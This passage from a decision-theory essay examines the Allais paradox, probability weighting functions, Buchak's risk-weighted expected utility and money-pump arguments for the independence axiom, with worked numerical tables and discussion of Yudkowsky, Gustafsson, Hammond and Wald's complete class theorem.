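The rule even allows a jump at certainty. Suppose w(p) = 0.95p for every p below 1, and w(1) = 1. The step from 99% to 100% then has a weight of 0.0595, while every other one-point step has a weight of 0.0095. Unlike a fixed bonus for certainty, the jump doesn't make a sure $24,000 better than a coin toss between $24,000 and $27,000, because both options guarantee at least $24,000 and the jump applies to that amount in each. But the jump breaks the continuity axiom. If the utility of $1 million is 0.97, no chance of $5 million below 100% is exactly as good as a sure $1 million.

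With a smooth, increasing w, however, a person violates only the independence axiom. Her preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous, and she never chooses a dominated lottery. If coherence in single choices means no more than this, it does not require the uniform measure. To show that the uniform measure is required, we need independence itself or an argument about a series of choices.

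### Squaring the probabilities in Allais's problem

Let w(p) = p², and again let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, u and 1. The step from 0.99 to 1 has a weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, and the step from 0.10 to 0.11 has a weight of 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. The last percentage point therefore counts more than nine times as much as the eleventh.

In both of Allais's choices, the riskier option raises the chance of $5 million from 0% to 10%, which adds 0.01(1 − u). What it takes away is 0.0199u in the choice between A and B, but only 0.0021u in the choice between C and D. A person prefers A to B if u is above about 0.334, and D to C if u is below about 0.826. Anyone whose u is between these numbers makes the Allais choices. With u = 0.5, for example, the values are:

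| Lottery | Expected utility | Value with w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.055 | 0.00605 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.01 |

This range includes the person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, whose u is about 0.66. We saw that she would need an enormous fear of disappointment to justify choosing A and D, but she needs none if she squares probabilities.

The exact shape of w matters less than the two steps. Some value of u produces the Allais choices whenever

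1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

When the two steps are closer in weight, fewer values of u produce the Allais choices. With w(p) = p^1.1, which departs much less from expected utility, u has to be between about 0.878 and 0.900.

### What the two Allais problems can rule out

A person who squares probabilities never reverses her choice in Yudkowsky's problem. If v is the utility of $24,000 on a scale where $27,000 is worth 1, she prefers the safer option in both choices when v is above (33/34)², or about 0.942.

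She can still reverse her choice when the problem has a common consequence. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her, so v = 0.889. Here are her values for Yudkowsky's two choices and for Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence version of the first one, with Yudkowsky's prizes:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 for sure, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 | 0.889 | 0.942 |
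| 34% chance of $24,000, or 33% chance of $27,000 | 0.103 | 0.109 |
| $24,000 for sure, or 33% chance of $27,000 and 66% chance of $24,000 | 0.889 | 0.883 |

An expected utility maximiser with her utilities would take the riskier option in both of Yudkowsky's choices and in the last row. She does the same in Yudkowsky's choices, but takes the sure money in the last row. Her uneven weights therefore don't show up in Yudkowsky's version, even though it looks like a simpler form of the same test.

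Power functions, w(p) = p^a, are the only continuous increasing weightings that guarantee a person will choose the same way when both chances are multiplied by the same number s. If the top prize has utility 1 and the worst outcome has utility 0, she prefers the middle prize for sure to a chance p of the top prize when the middle prize's utility is above w(p). Multiplying both chances by s changes this threshold to w(sp)/w(s). The two thresholds are always equal only if w(sp) = w(s)w(p), so halving a chance must multiply its weight by the same number wherever it starts.

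Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008), in *Parametric Weighting Functions*, prove the general result for lotteries with more outcomes. They assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, respect dominance, and satisfy a weak form of independence. According to this weaker axiom, if two lotteries give the same chance of reaching some level of outcome, changing that chance equally in both, and nothing else, does not affect which lottery is better. This axiom doesn't settle Allais's problem, because A and B give different chances of at least $1 million and of $5 million. Under these assumptions, a person who never reverses her preference between two lotteries when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor must have rank-dependent preferences with a power weighting function.

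They also consider moving the same amount of probability from the worst outcome to the best in both lotteries. People whose preferences never change when this happens either maximise expected utility or have an exponential weighting function:

w(p) = (e^(cp) − 1)/(e^c − 1)

where c can be any number except 0. Only expected utility passes both tests, because w(p) = p is the only function that belongs to both families.

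In Allais's own problem, however, the common 89 points move from nothing to the middle prize. This changes the chance of winning at least $1 million but not the chance of winning $5 million. With an exponential function, the move changes the weight of the point at risk but not the weight of the ten points that compensate for it, so the preference can reverse. If c = 2, a person makes the Allais choices when u is between about 0.602 and 0.900, and chooses 1A and 2B in Yudkowsky's version when v is between about 0.934 and 0.960.

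| Change to both lotteries | Weighting functions that never produce a reversal |
|---|---|
| Multiply all chances of winning by the same factor | Powers, including w(p) = p |
| Move equal probability from the worst outcome to the best | Exponentials, and w(p) = p |
| Move equal probability from the worst outcome to a middle one | w(p) = p only |

The last row follows from the earlier argument about equal steps. To rule out every uneven w, though, researchers would have to ask many common-consequence questions that vary the common probability and the prizes. Allais's single pair compares only the step from 0.10 to 0.11 with the step from 0.99 to 1, so w could be uneven elsewhere. A consistent answer to Allais's pair is also weak evidence for expected utility, because someone with u = 0.9 who squares probabilities chooses A and C, and so does an expected utility maximiser with u = 0.95.

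### Allais's case for security

Avoiding dominated options isn't enough to make uneven weighting reasonable. Allais thought uneven weighting could be reasonable. Mongin argues that Allais meant his problem as an objection to expected utility as an account of how a rational person may choose, and that later economists overlooked this when they began to treat the paradox mainly as evidence about behaviour.

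Allais's "abstract definition" of rationality requires only that a person rank her options in a consistent order, use objective probabilities when they are available, and respect stochastic dominance. Someone who squares probabilities in Quiggin's formula meets all three conditions, so the definition does not imply expected utility.

He gave a reason for the Allais choices that many people recognise. A very prudent person takes A because it guarantees a large sum. Neither C nor D guarantees anything, so she can reasonably choose the one with the higher average payoff.

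Allais's other argument applies even when no option is certain. He thought the chances in a lottery could complement each other. A person may value 11 chances in 100 of winning $1 million differently depending on whether the other 89 also pay $1 million or pay nothing. A defender of independence will reply that only one ticket is drawn. But this doesn't answer Allais directly, since he was talking about how good a person's whole set of chances is before the draw, when she has all of them.

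Mongin thinks these are genuine reasons but support only a modest conclusion. If rationality is just consistency among choices, a taste for security is neither rational nor irrational, like how quickly extra money loses its value to someone. A critic then can't call choosing A and D irrational merely because it expresses such a taste, and Allais can't call choosing A and C irrational either.

Allais sometimes went further, writing that for a very prudent person, following independence could itself be irrational. Mongin finds a basis for this claim in Allais's descriptions of people rather than choices. On this reading, a rational person acts consistently on general rules that she has thought about and is prepared to defend. If one of her rules is to protect a guaranteed minimum, she has a reason to choose A. But to show that she must choose A and D, one would have to show that her rules exclude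 the other combinations, which most alternatives to expected utility also allow. Allais probably had not worked out all these steps.

### Buchak's theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a fuller defence in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, uses the same formula as Quiggin's. Easwaran points out that Quiggin used it to describe how people actually choose, while Buchak uses it to describe how they may rationally choose.

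Expected utility theory represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and her desires as utilities. Buchak adds a weighting function to represent the person's attitude to risk. Two people can agree about the odds and about what every outcome would be worth to them, yet disagree about how much a better best case makes up for a worse worst case. Expected utility theory can explain their disagreement only by a difference in utilities, for example that the more cautious person gets less out of a second million, even if she denies it.

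Diecidue and colleagues note that in a rank-dependent theory, a person's preferences determine the weighting function uniquely and the utilities up to the usual choice of scale. We can therefore use her choices to tell caution about risk apart from the declining value of money.

Buchak justifies the extra ingredient by appealing to means and ends. A person chooses a lottery for the outcomes it might bring, so an improvement in any possible outcome has to make the lottery better. This requires w to be strictly increasing. But this requirement doesn't determine how to weigh an improvement in one possible outcome against a loss in another, and Buchak sees no reason why the two must be weighed in proportion to their probabilities.

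*Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) applies this to Allais's problem. C and D have the same worst outcome and nearly the same chance of avoiding it, so one might as well try for the larger prize. A's worst outcome is much better than B's, and this outweighs everything else. Someone who reasons this way gives more weight to worse outcomes, as a function such as p² does.

Other philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, argue that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Buchak responds to both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015). Pettigrew also argues that expected utility theory can represent the preferences Buchak's theory allows. One way to attempt this is to redescribe the outcomes, which brings back the problem of deciding when two outcomes are really different.

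### Is the million ever certain?

The defence of A relies on its guaranteed $1 million, but a person who takes A still can't be sure of a good life, because they could fall ill, lose a lawsuit or have a miserable marriage. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that these background risks undermine Buchak's explanation of the Allais choices.

An expected utility maximiser can ignore such risks when she compares the lotteries. If $1 million leads to many possible lives, she can replace them all with their average utility without changing her answer. A person who weights probabilities by rank can't do this. Thoma and Weisberg's example is a lottery with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. With w(p) = p², its value is 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9. Combining the two worse outcomes into one changes that value. By the same formula, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4, so the lottery becomes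 a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which is worth only 4/9.

Buchak accepts that the formula therefore has to apply to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg try this with Allais's lotteries. They use utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, but treat each as the centre of a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With w(p) = p², the values become:

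| Lottery | If money is the final outcome | With life's other risks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.012 | −0.079 |
| D | 0.020 | −0.073 |

With the background risks included, the person chooses B and D, and no longer makes the Allais choices.

We can see why from her chance of a life with a utility of at least 1.1. If money were all that mattered, A would give her no chance of this and B a 10% chance, and the squares would be 0 and 0.01. With the other risks included, A gives her about a 31% chance, because things may go better than expected, and B about a 37% chance. The squares are now about 0.095 and 0.140, so B's advantage at this level is more than four times as large. The chance of $5 million now adds points closer to the middle of the probability scale, where they have more weight than at the bottom.

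Thoma and Weisberg then look for other numbers that would restore the Allais choices. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they find no power between 1 and 10 that works. At 0.19, only powers somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6 work. At 0.1, anything from 2.05 to almost 2.9 works, but the person would have to believe that life is implausibly safe, with only about 8 chances in a trillion trillion that bad luck would cancel out the whole benefit of the million. They also consider powers this high extreme. Even someone who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally turns down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $299.

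Buchak replies that the curves should have a different shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a long tail only on the bad side. The curve for winning nothing should have a long tail on the good side. She also lowers the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3, since it would be below 2 for someone with logarithmic utility who has less than about $340,000. With these changes, squaring probabilities gives the Allais choices again, at a spread she puts at up to 0.17.

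This helps less than it seems to, because the 0.17 measures the width of the curve before it is skewed, and skewing narrows it to a standard deviation of about 0.106. A person with the million still has only about a one in three million chance of ending up no better off than she could expect to be without it. It is also unclear why a million dollars should cut off the good surprises as well as the bad ones. Buchak herself calls all these models speculative, because nobody knows how people who make the Allais choices picture the rest of their lives.

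Her other reply is that Allais's question is a thought experiment, so we should treat $1 million as simply good and ignore what might go wrong later. Similarly, when philosophers ask whether to divert a runaway trolley to save five people, they don't accept the answer that somebody might notice it in time. People who do face the simple choice are reasoning soundly, in a way her theory represents, while people whose choice is more complicated are applying good reasoning to the wrong case. Either way, she argues, the example reveals a kind of reasoning that expected utility theory leaves out.

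This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it gives up much of the case for defending people who choose this way. Someone offered A and B in real life would still face all the other risks in her life. She might answer that she can decide for herself which of them to consider when she makes a choice. Thoma and Weisberg quote the philosopher Edward McClennen, who argued that an agent has to set her horizon somewhere and treat what lies beyond it as a closed box. But the risk of illness that she leaves out here will matter to her when she buys health insurance. What she counts as a final outcome would then change from one decision to the next, and so would her preferences.

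Buchak also cannot defend the simple version as a useful shortcut. She accepts that, given some plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility theory recommend nearly the same choices once all of life's risks are included. Thoma and Weisberg conclude that maximising expected utility over the money is the better shortcut, because it gives the same answer whether or not the other risks are included.

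Their objection doesn't show that coherence requires every point of probability to count the same. The person in their model still squares her probabilities and still never chooses a dominated lottery. The only change is that she stops choosing A, because she no longer has a certain outcome to protect.

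## Do the paid switches show that uneven weighting is irrational?

Someone who weights probabilities by rank never chooses a dominated lottery in a single choice. A critic can still try to construct a series of choices that each look right to her at the time but together leave her worse off than if she had done nothing. Yudkowsky's money pump is meant to do this to people who make the Allais choices.

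### Two pennies

In Yudkowsky's game, the organiser rolls a 100-sided die at noon, and the player wins nothing unless it shows 34 or less. If it does, the organiser checks a switch at 12:05. Setting A pays her $24,000 for sure, and setting B gives her a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A, and moving it costs a penny.

If she has the common preferences, she wants B before noon and pays a penny to switch to it. If the die then shows 12, she wants the sure $24,000 and pays another penny to go back to A.

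| First die | Player who pays for both switches | Player who never touches the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–34 | $23,999.98 | $24,000 |
| 35–100 | loses 1 cent | nothing |

The player does better by leaving the switch alone, whatever the die shows. Although the average loss is only 1.34 cents, and the organiser pays out $8,160 on average to collect it, the player has paid for two moves that cancel out.

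One of Yudkowsky's readers said he would happily pay both pennies and not regret it, just as he doesn't regret buying health insurance in a year when he stays well. But insurance pays out if he falls ill, whereas no roll of the dice makes the two pennies worth paying.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky repeats the argument with a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A or gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. A person who prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, but prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, pays to move the switch to B before the toss and pays again to move it back to A if the coin lands tails.

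### A trap for people who square probabilities

Neither game lets us exploit a person who squares probabilities, because she never reverses her choice when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. To exploit her, we have to give her $1 million instead of nothing when the switch doesn't matter.

Suppose the organiser draws one of 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million whether the switch is set to A or B. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays $1 million, while B pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on the other ten. Before he reveals the ticket, the organiser announces whether it is one of the first 11. The player can pay a penny to move the switch before the announcement, and another penny to move it afterwards.

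Before the announcement, the two settings are Allais's lotteries A and B. If $1 million has a utility of 0.6, A is worth 0.6 to her and B is worth 0.9801 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.592. If she then hears that her ticket is one of the first 11, B becomes a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)², or about 0.826, to her.

| When she values the settings | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.600 | 0.592 |
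| After hearing that the ticket is one of the first 11 | 0.600 | 0.826 |

If the switch starts at B, she pays a penny to set it to A. If her ticket is one of the first 11, she pays another penny to set it back to B.

| Ticket | Player who pays for both switches | Player who leaves the switch at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses 2 cents | nothing |
| 2–11 | $5 million less 2 cents | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million less 1 cent | $1 million |

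She pays first to switch to the safe option and then to switch to the risky one, the reverse of the order in Yudkowsky's game. Before the announcement, the 10% chance of $5 million has a weight of only 0.01, too little to make up for the 1% risk of nothing. The announcement raises that risk to about 9%, but it also raises the chance of $5 million to about 91%, which squaring reduces by a much smaller proportion. The second switch is worth 0.226 in utility to her, more than a third of the utility of a sure million, so the organiser could charge far more than a penny for it.

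One of two versions of this game will catch anyone who chooses A and D and pays for switches in this way. Suppose a player hears that her ticket is one of the first 11. If she now prefers the 10/11 chance of $5 million, the version above catches her, because she preferred A beforehand. If she now prefers the sure million, a second version catches her. In that version the other 89 tickets pay nothing, so the settings are Allais's C and D, and she pays for D before the announcement and for the sure million after it.

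A player who finds the sure million and the 10/11 chance equally good is harder to exploit, because she has no reason to pay for the second switch. The organiser could add a small bonus to the $5 million prize. She would then want B after the announcement, but we have to assume that the bonus is too small to change her earlier preference for A. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that versions of the independence axiom differ in how much they support expected utility and in the assumptions that arguments like this one need to defend them.

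### What the trap takes for granted

The player pays twice only if three things are true of her:

- She judges a draw in two stages by its final probabilities.
- After she hears the news, only what can still happen matters to her.
- When she pays for the first switch, she doesn't take into account that she will later pay to undo it.

Someone could reject the first premise and value the game one stage at a time. Our player would then see setting B as an 89% chance of something worth 0.6 and an 11% chance of something worth 0.826. Squaring the 11% as before, she would value B at 0.6 + 0.0121 × 0.226, or about 0.603. This is more than 0.6, so she would prefer B both before and after the announcement and never pay to move the switch.

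But she then values the same final chances at 0.603 if they come in two stages and at 0.592 if they come in one. Suppose somebody offers her a single draw with the same 10% chance of $5 million, an 89.5% chance of $1 million and a 0.5% chance of nothing. She values it at about 0.598, so she turns it down for the two-stage game, which has the same chance of $5 million and twice the risk of nothing. By valuing each stage separately, she avoids wasting pennies but chooses a lottery with plainly worse final probabilities.

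The second premise is often called consequentialism, though it has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed what follows from combining it with dynamic consistency, which requires a person to carry out the plan she made before the uncertainty began to resolve. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post published on LessWrong in March 2026, presents his result as the strongest case for the axiom.

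Independence follows from consequentialism and dynamic consistency if a person judges a two-stage draw by its final probabilities. Suppose she prefers X to Y, and a draw gives her a chance p of reaching that choice and otherwise gives her Z. By consequentialism, she picks X if she reaches the choice, whatever Z would have been. By dynamic consistency, this was also her plan before the draw. So before the draw she prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (otherwise Z), which is the independence axiom.

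A person who violates the axiom while respecting final probabilities therefore has to give up dynamic consistency, by changing her mind along the way, or consequentialism, by letting Z affect her choice after Z has become impossible.

### Foreseeing the second switch

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why he would pay the first penny. He knew he would want A after the die roll, so he would leave the switch at A and pay nothing.

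This is a good reply to the original version. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that when a player doesn't know what is coming, losing money to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. By his definition, a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational person would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

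Decision theorists call a person naive if she picks the best plan available and starts on it without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. She predicts what she will do there and takes that as given when deciding what to do at the choice before it.

In the ticket game, our sophisticated player knows that she will want B if her ticket is one of the first 11. Paying to set the switch to A would only give her lottery B minus a penny or two, so she leaves it at B and pays nothing.

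We can still get her to give up money unnecessarily by changing the game slightly. Let the switch start at A, and let the organiser offer, before the announcement, to lock it there for a dollar. If she refuses, she will move the switch to B when she hears that her ticket is one of the first 11, so refusing is worth about 0.592 to her. If she accepts, she gets $1 million less a dollar for certain, which is worth almost exactly 0.6. So she pays the dollar, even though she could have had the full $1 million for certain by refusing the lock and leaving the switch at A.

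This meets Gustafsson's definition, because she knew all the rules and correctly predicted her own behaviour. He uses a similar device against a coffee drinker with circular preferences. She prefers one lump of sugar to two, and two to three, because she can't taste the difference and wants less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. She starts with a one-lump cup and can pay now to keep it. If she doesn't, she can take two lumps or go on to a final choice between three lumps and one. She foresees that she would pick three at the end, and would therefore take two before that. She would rather pay a little for one lump than end up with two, so she pays to keep the cup she already has.

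Both traps end as soon as the player accepts the first offer. Many arguments from backward reasoning assume that a person would still trust herself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson points out that when the recommended choice ends the problem, the argument only needs to assume that the person would trust herself at points she could reach without a mistake.

The sophisticated player also has a reason to avoid free information. Suppose the organiser lets her decide whether to hear the announcement before she sets the switch. If she hears it, she will choose B whenever her ticket is one of the first 11, which gives her lottery B overall. If she doesn't, she sets the switch to A and gets the sure million. She would rather not hear it, and would pay a little to keep the organiser quiet. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed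 that this is a general problem for people who violate independence. An expected utility maximiser never has this reason to refuse information, because she can do at least as well by listening as by ignoring it.

People do pay to restrict their own later choices, and we don't always call them irrational. A person trying to give up smoking, for example, might pay a friend to hide her cigarettes because she expects a craving to change what she wants. Our player's utilities and weights stay the same throughout, but she still has to protect herself from her own later choices.

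Briggs (2015), in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues this way against Buchak's theory. Preferences that the theory allows can lead a person, over a series of choices, to a strategy that does worse than another available one in every possible state of the world. In the lock example, the player ends up a dollar worse off whichever ticket comes up.

### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different solution in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser ranks complete plans at the start, picks the best one and carries it out without reconsidering. In the ticket game, she pays one penny to set the switch to A and leaves it there. She doesn't need a lock, and hearing the announcement doesn't harm her.

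Here is how the three players behave when the switch starts at B:

| Player | Before the announcement | If the ticket is one of the first 11 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays to set A | Pays to set B | Two payments that cancel out |
| Sophisticated | Leaves B | Leaves B | Gets a lottery worth 0.592 when a sure million was worth 0.600 |
| Resolute | Pays to set A | Leaves A | Keeps a sure million worth 0.600 when B would be worth 0.826 |

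The resolute player's policy has a drawback after the announcement. Someone with the same utilities and weights who has not played the game would choose a 10/11 chance of $5 million over a sure $1 million. The resolute player has the same two options but takes the million, because 89 tickets that nobody drew would also have paid a million.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, argues that it isn't a mistake to keep counting the 89 tickets once they are out of play. Someone who rejects independence thinks that the parts of a lottery affect one another's value, so in his view a risk she has already borne can still matter to her. Asking her to forget the tickets assumes that they never mattered, which is the point in dispute.

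His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would keep tossing forever.

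The mother is clearly reasonable, but a defender of independence can explain her behaviour too. A treat a child won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat a parent simply handed over, and it is reasonable to care about the difference. Our player can't use this explanation unless she also thinks that the 89 undrawn tickets change what her million is worth, which would reopen the argument about when two outcomes are really different. Without that belief, she gets little support from the mother's case.

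Gustafsson asks what the resolute player wants after the announcement. If she still prefers the 10/11 chance, she is acting against her own preference when she chooses, which looks like a failure to pursue what she wants. If her resolve has changed her preference, so that she now prefers the million, she escapes the trap with new preferences, and this doesn't vindicate her original ones. In most of the book, he assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on the parts of the decision tree that a person can still reach.

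Machina would answer that she has preferred the same whole plan all along and is still acting on that preference. I think this makes her consistent, but it also makes her choice depend on when she first thought about the problem. If she had learned of the game only after the announcement, she would have had no plan to keep and would have taken the 10/11 chance. And if a plan made this morning binds her, it is hard to say why she shouldn't also count every earlier risk she has survived. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have to settle where her plan begins, because risks that are over drop out of her calculation.

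Being resolute also doesn't favour any particular weights. It protects a player whether she squares probabilities, cubes them or leaves them alone, so she still needs a separate reason to think her original plan was a good one.

### Which premise do people reject?

These arguments concern what a person could defend, but experiments can show what people do. Kahneman and Tversky asked 141 people about a game that ended with nothing three times out of four. The rest of the time, players got the option they had chosen before the game began, either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The certain 3,000 was chosen by 78% of them. But when Kahneman and Tversky described the same final chances as a single draw, with a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize.

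Most of these people apparently ignored the first stage, even though they had to choose before it. In Yudkowsky's game, people like them would leave the switch at A because they would already see A as the certain option. They would avoid the money pump by rejecting the premise about final probabilities.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, designed an experiment to find out which premise fails. They broke the common-ratio problem into a chain of versions, each slightly different from the next, and gave different versions to different groups. Some subjects chose between two single draws, some committed to a choice before a first-stage draw, some chose only after surviving that draw, and some made the same choice with no earlier draw. If every premise held, the groups would choose alike.

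Choices differed most clearly between people who committed themselves before the first draw and people who chose after surviving it. This violates what Cubitt and colleagues call timing independence, which corresponds to dynamic consistency, the principle that what a person does when the time comes should match what she would have planned. They found no comparable difference between people who had survived an earlier draw and people who had never faced one, as we would expect if past risks don't matter to them.

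On this evidence, people behave more like naive choosers than like McClennen's or Machina's. They treat the later choice as a fresh one, and it doesn't match their plans. But comparing groups cannot show that any one person would change her mind, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Nobody in this experiment had to pay to switch, so we can't infer from it how many people would pay the second penny. The result also conflicts with Kahneman and Tversky's, in which people who committed themselves in advance chose much as if there were no first stage.

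### What Wald's theorem assumes

Yudkowsky offers the switches as a glimpse of a more general argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he writes that the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, and that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. In a footnote, he calls his own examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", rather than theorems.

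In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) explains the theorem with the example of a farmer who wants apples and doesn't care about carrots. She doesn't know whether she lives in a normal world, where planting apples yields ten apples, or a weird one, where planting carrots yields five apples and planting apples yields only carrots. She can plant either crop or let a coin decide.

| Policy | Apples in the normal world | Apples in the weird world |
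|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 5 on average | 2.5 on average |
| Plant nothing | 0 | 0 |

Planting nothing is a bad policy because tossing a coin does better in both worlds. The other three policies are undominated, meaning that no policy does better than any of them in one world without doing worse in the other. According to the theorem, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds, and every policy that maximises expected utility for probabilities above zero is undominated. Here the probabilities are 1/3 for the normal world and 2/3 for the weird one, which give all three policies an average of 10/3 apples.

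The proof is geometric. We plot each policy as a point, with its result in one world on the horizontal axis and its result in the other on the vertical axis. Because the farmer can mix policies at random, every point on a straight line between two pure policies is also available. An unbeaten policy lies on the upper edge of the resulting shape, so we can draw a straight line through it with every other policy on or below the line. The slope of that line gives the probabilities.

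But the shape has a straight edge only because we scored the coin toss at 5 and 2.5, halfway between its two results. Carlsmith points out that the theorem starts with a utility function, and that a mixed policy's value within each world is already an expected utility. Wald's own version also scores a statistician's rule in each possible state of the world by its average loss, using the known chances of the data.

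This assumption is the uniform measure for known chances, so the theorem can't be used to prove that measure. We can check by having the farmer square probabilities, which makes a coin toss for ten apples worth 2.5 to her and a coin toss for five worth 1.25. No other policy does better in one world without doing worse in the other, so the coin toss is unbeaten by her own valuations. Yet whatever probabilities we give the two worlds, its expected value is at most half that of the better pure policy, so she can choose an unbeaten policy without maximising expected utility.

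Carlsmith also points out that the theorem implies only that some probabilities would justify the farmer's choice, not that her choice fits the probabilities she has. Suppose she is 99% sure that she lives in the normal world. Planting apples then has an expected yield of 9.9 and planting carrots 0.05, but planting carrots is still unbeaten because nothing else does as well in the weird world. In Allais's problem the chances are given, and the question is whether a person has to multiply by them.

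### Trading at consistent rates

Another argument in Yudkowsky's essay comes closer to the exchange rates in the Allais choices. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. This could not have happened if she had kept to one exchange rate.

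We can set a similar trap for someone who chooses A and D, without any announcement or change of mind. Let one ticket settle both of Allais's choices, and let her keep the winnings from both:

| Ticket | A and D together | B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2–11 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million |

A and D together pay the same as B and C together on every ticket. If she starts with B and C, then pays a penny to swap B for A and another to swap C for D, she ends up two cents poorer whichever ticket is drawn.

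She can avoid paying for the swaps by evaluating the gambles together. Once she knows that one ticket settles both choices, she can see that the swaps gain her nothing, and someone who squares probabilities and applies the weights to her total winnings will refuse to pay. Carlsmith points out that a person's rate of exchange between apples and oranges can change with how many of each she already has, without her necessarily losing anything by it. Someone who defends A and D says that her rate for probability likewise depends on what she holds on the other 89 tickets. So the paid switches show that people who value each gamble as if they held nothing else can end up paying for nothing, but they don't show that the rate has to be the same everywhere.

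### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on LessWrong have often cited a family of theorems as proof of a stronger claim, that anyone who doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser will follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that another available strategy beats. In 2023 a critic concerned with predictions about advanced AI systems went through the theorems usually cited and argued that none of them has this conclusion.

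The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms about preference that don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that a person whose probabilities don't add up properly will accept bets that lose overall whatever happens, but they constrain her beliefs, not her attitude to risk. A theorem by the physicist Richard Cox also concerns only degrees of belief. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that a person can rank all the results in each world.

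Defenders replied that every theorem has assumptions. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rests on several disputed conditions, but nobody says that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. One defender suggested repairing the claim by stating its assumptions openly. The repaired claim is that anyone with complete and transitive preferences must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy.

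This repair may be enough for the original dispute, which was mainly about completeness, but it isn't enough for the Allais choices. The resolute player who squares probabilities has complete and transitive preferences. She ranks whole plans by their final probabilities and never prefers a dominated lottery, so she never picks a plan that another plan beats on every ticket. Because she then carries out her plan, she follows no dominated strategy in any series of choices that she can survey from the start, even though she doesn't maximise expected utility. A theorem that rules her out needs a premise about what she may consider later on, such as Hammond's consequentialism.

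The critic proposed a rule for people with incomplete preferences, who may find one option neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. They should never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The rule protects them from losing money this way, and it never makes them act against a preference, because it only affects choices between options they can't rank. Our player could adopt the rule too, and would then refuse to pay to get B back after turning it down for free. But after the announcement she can rank her options, and in a fresh choice she would strongly prefer B. The rule would therefore make her act against that preference, just as being resolute would.

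Hammond showed that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. *On The Independence Axiom* keeps dynamic consistency, gives up consequentialism, and defends the Allais choices as a sensible response to a person's total risk. The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that geometry can be consistent without it.

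The logic is sound, but a commenter found two problems with the rest of the case. The post originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. The commenter pointed out that they can end up paying for something they could have had for free, as our player does with the lock, and the author added a correction. The commenter also noted that rank-dependent utility began as a description of how people behave, so its existence is weak evidence that the axiom is too demanding a standard for rationality.

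The post's main example of a resolute agent is an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. She acts as if her utility were logarithmic when gains and losses multiply her wealth, and as if it were linear when they add to it. The post treats this change as a violation of independence. Critics replied that the investor has one fixed aim and adjusts her bets to her circumstances, as any expected utility maximiser would. When gains and losses multiply her wealth, she maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth, counting every point of probability equally. If she has $50,000 and can choose one lottery from each of Allais's pairs, she takes B and D.

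## Where between 0 and 1 do people's choices depart from the uniform measure?

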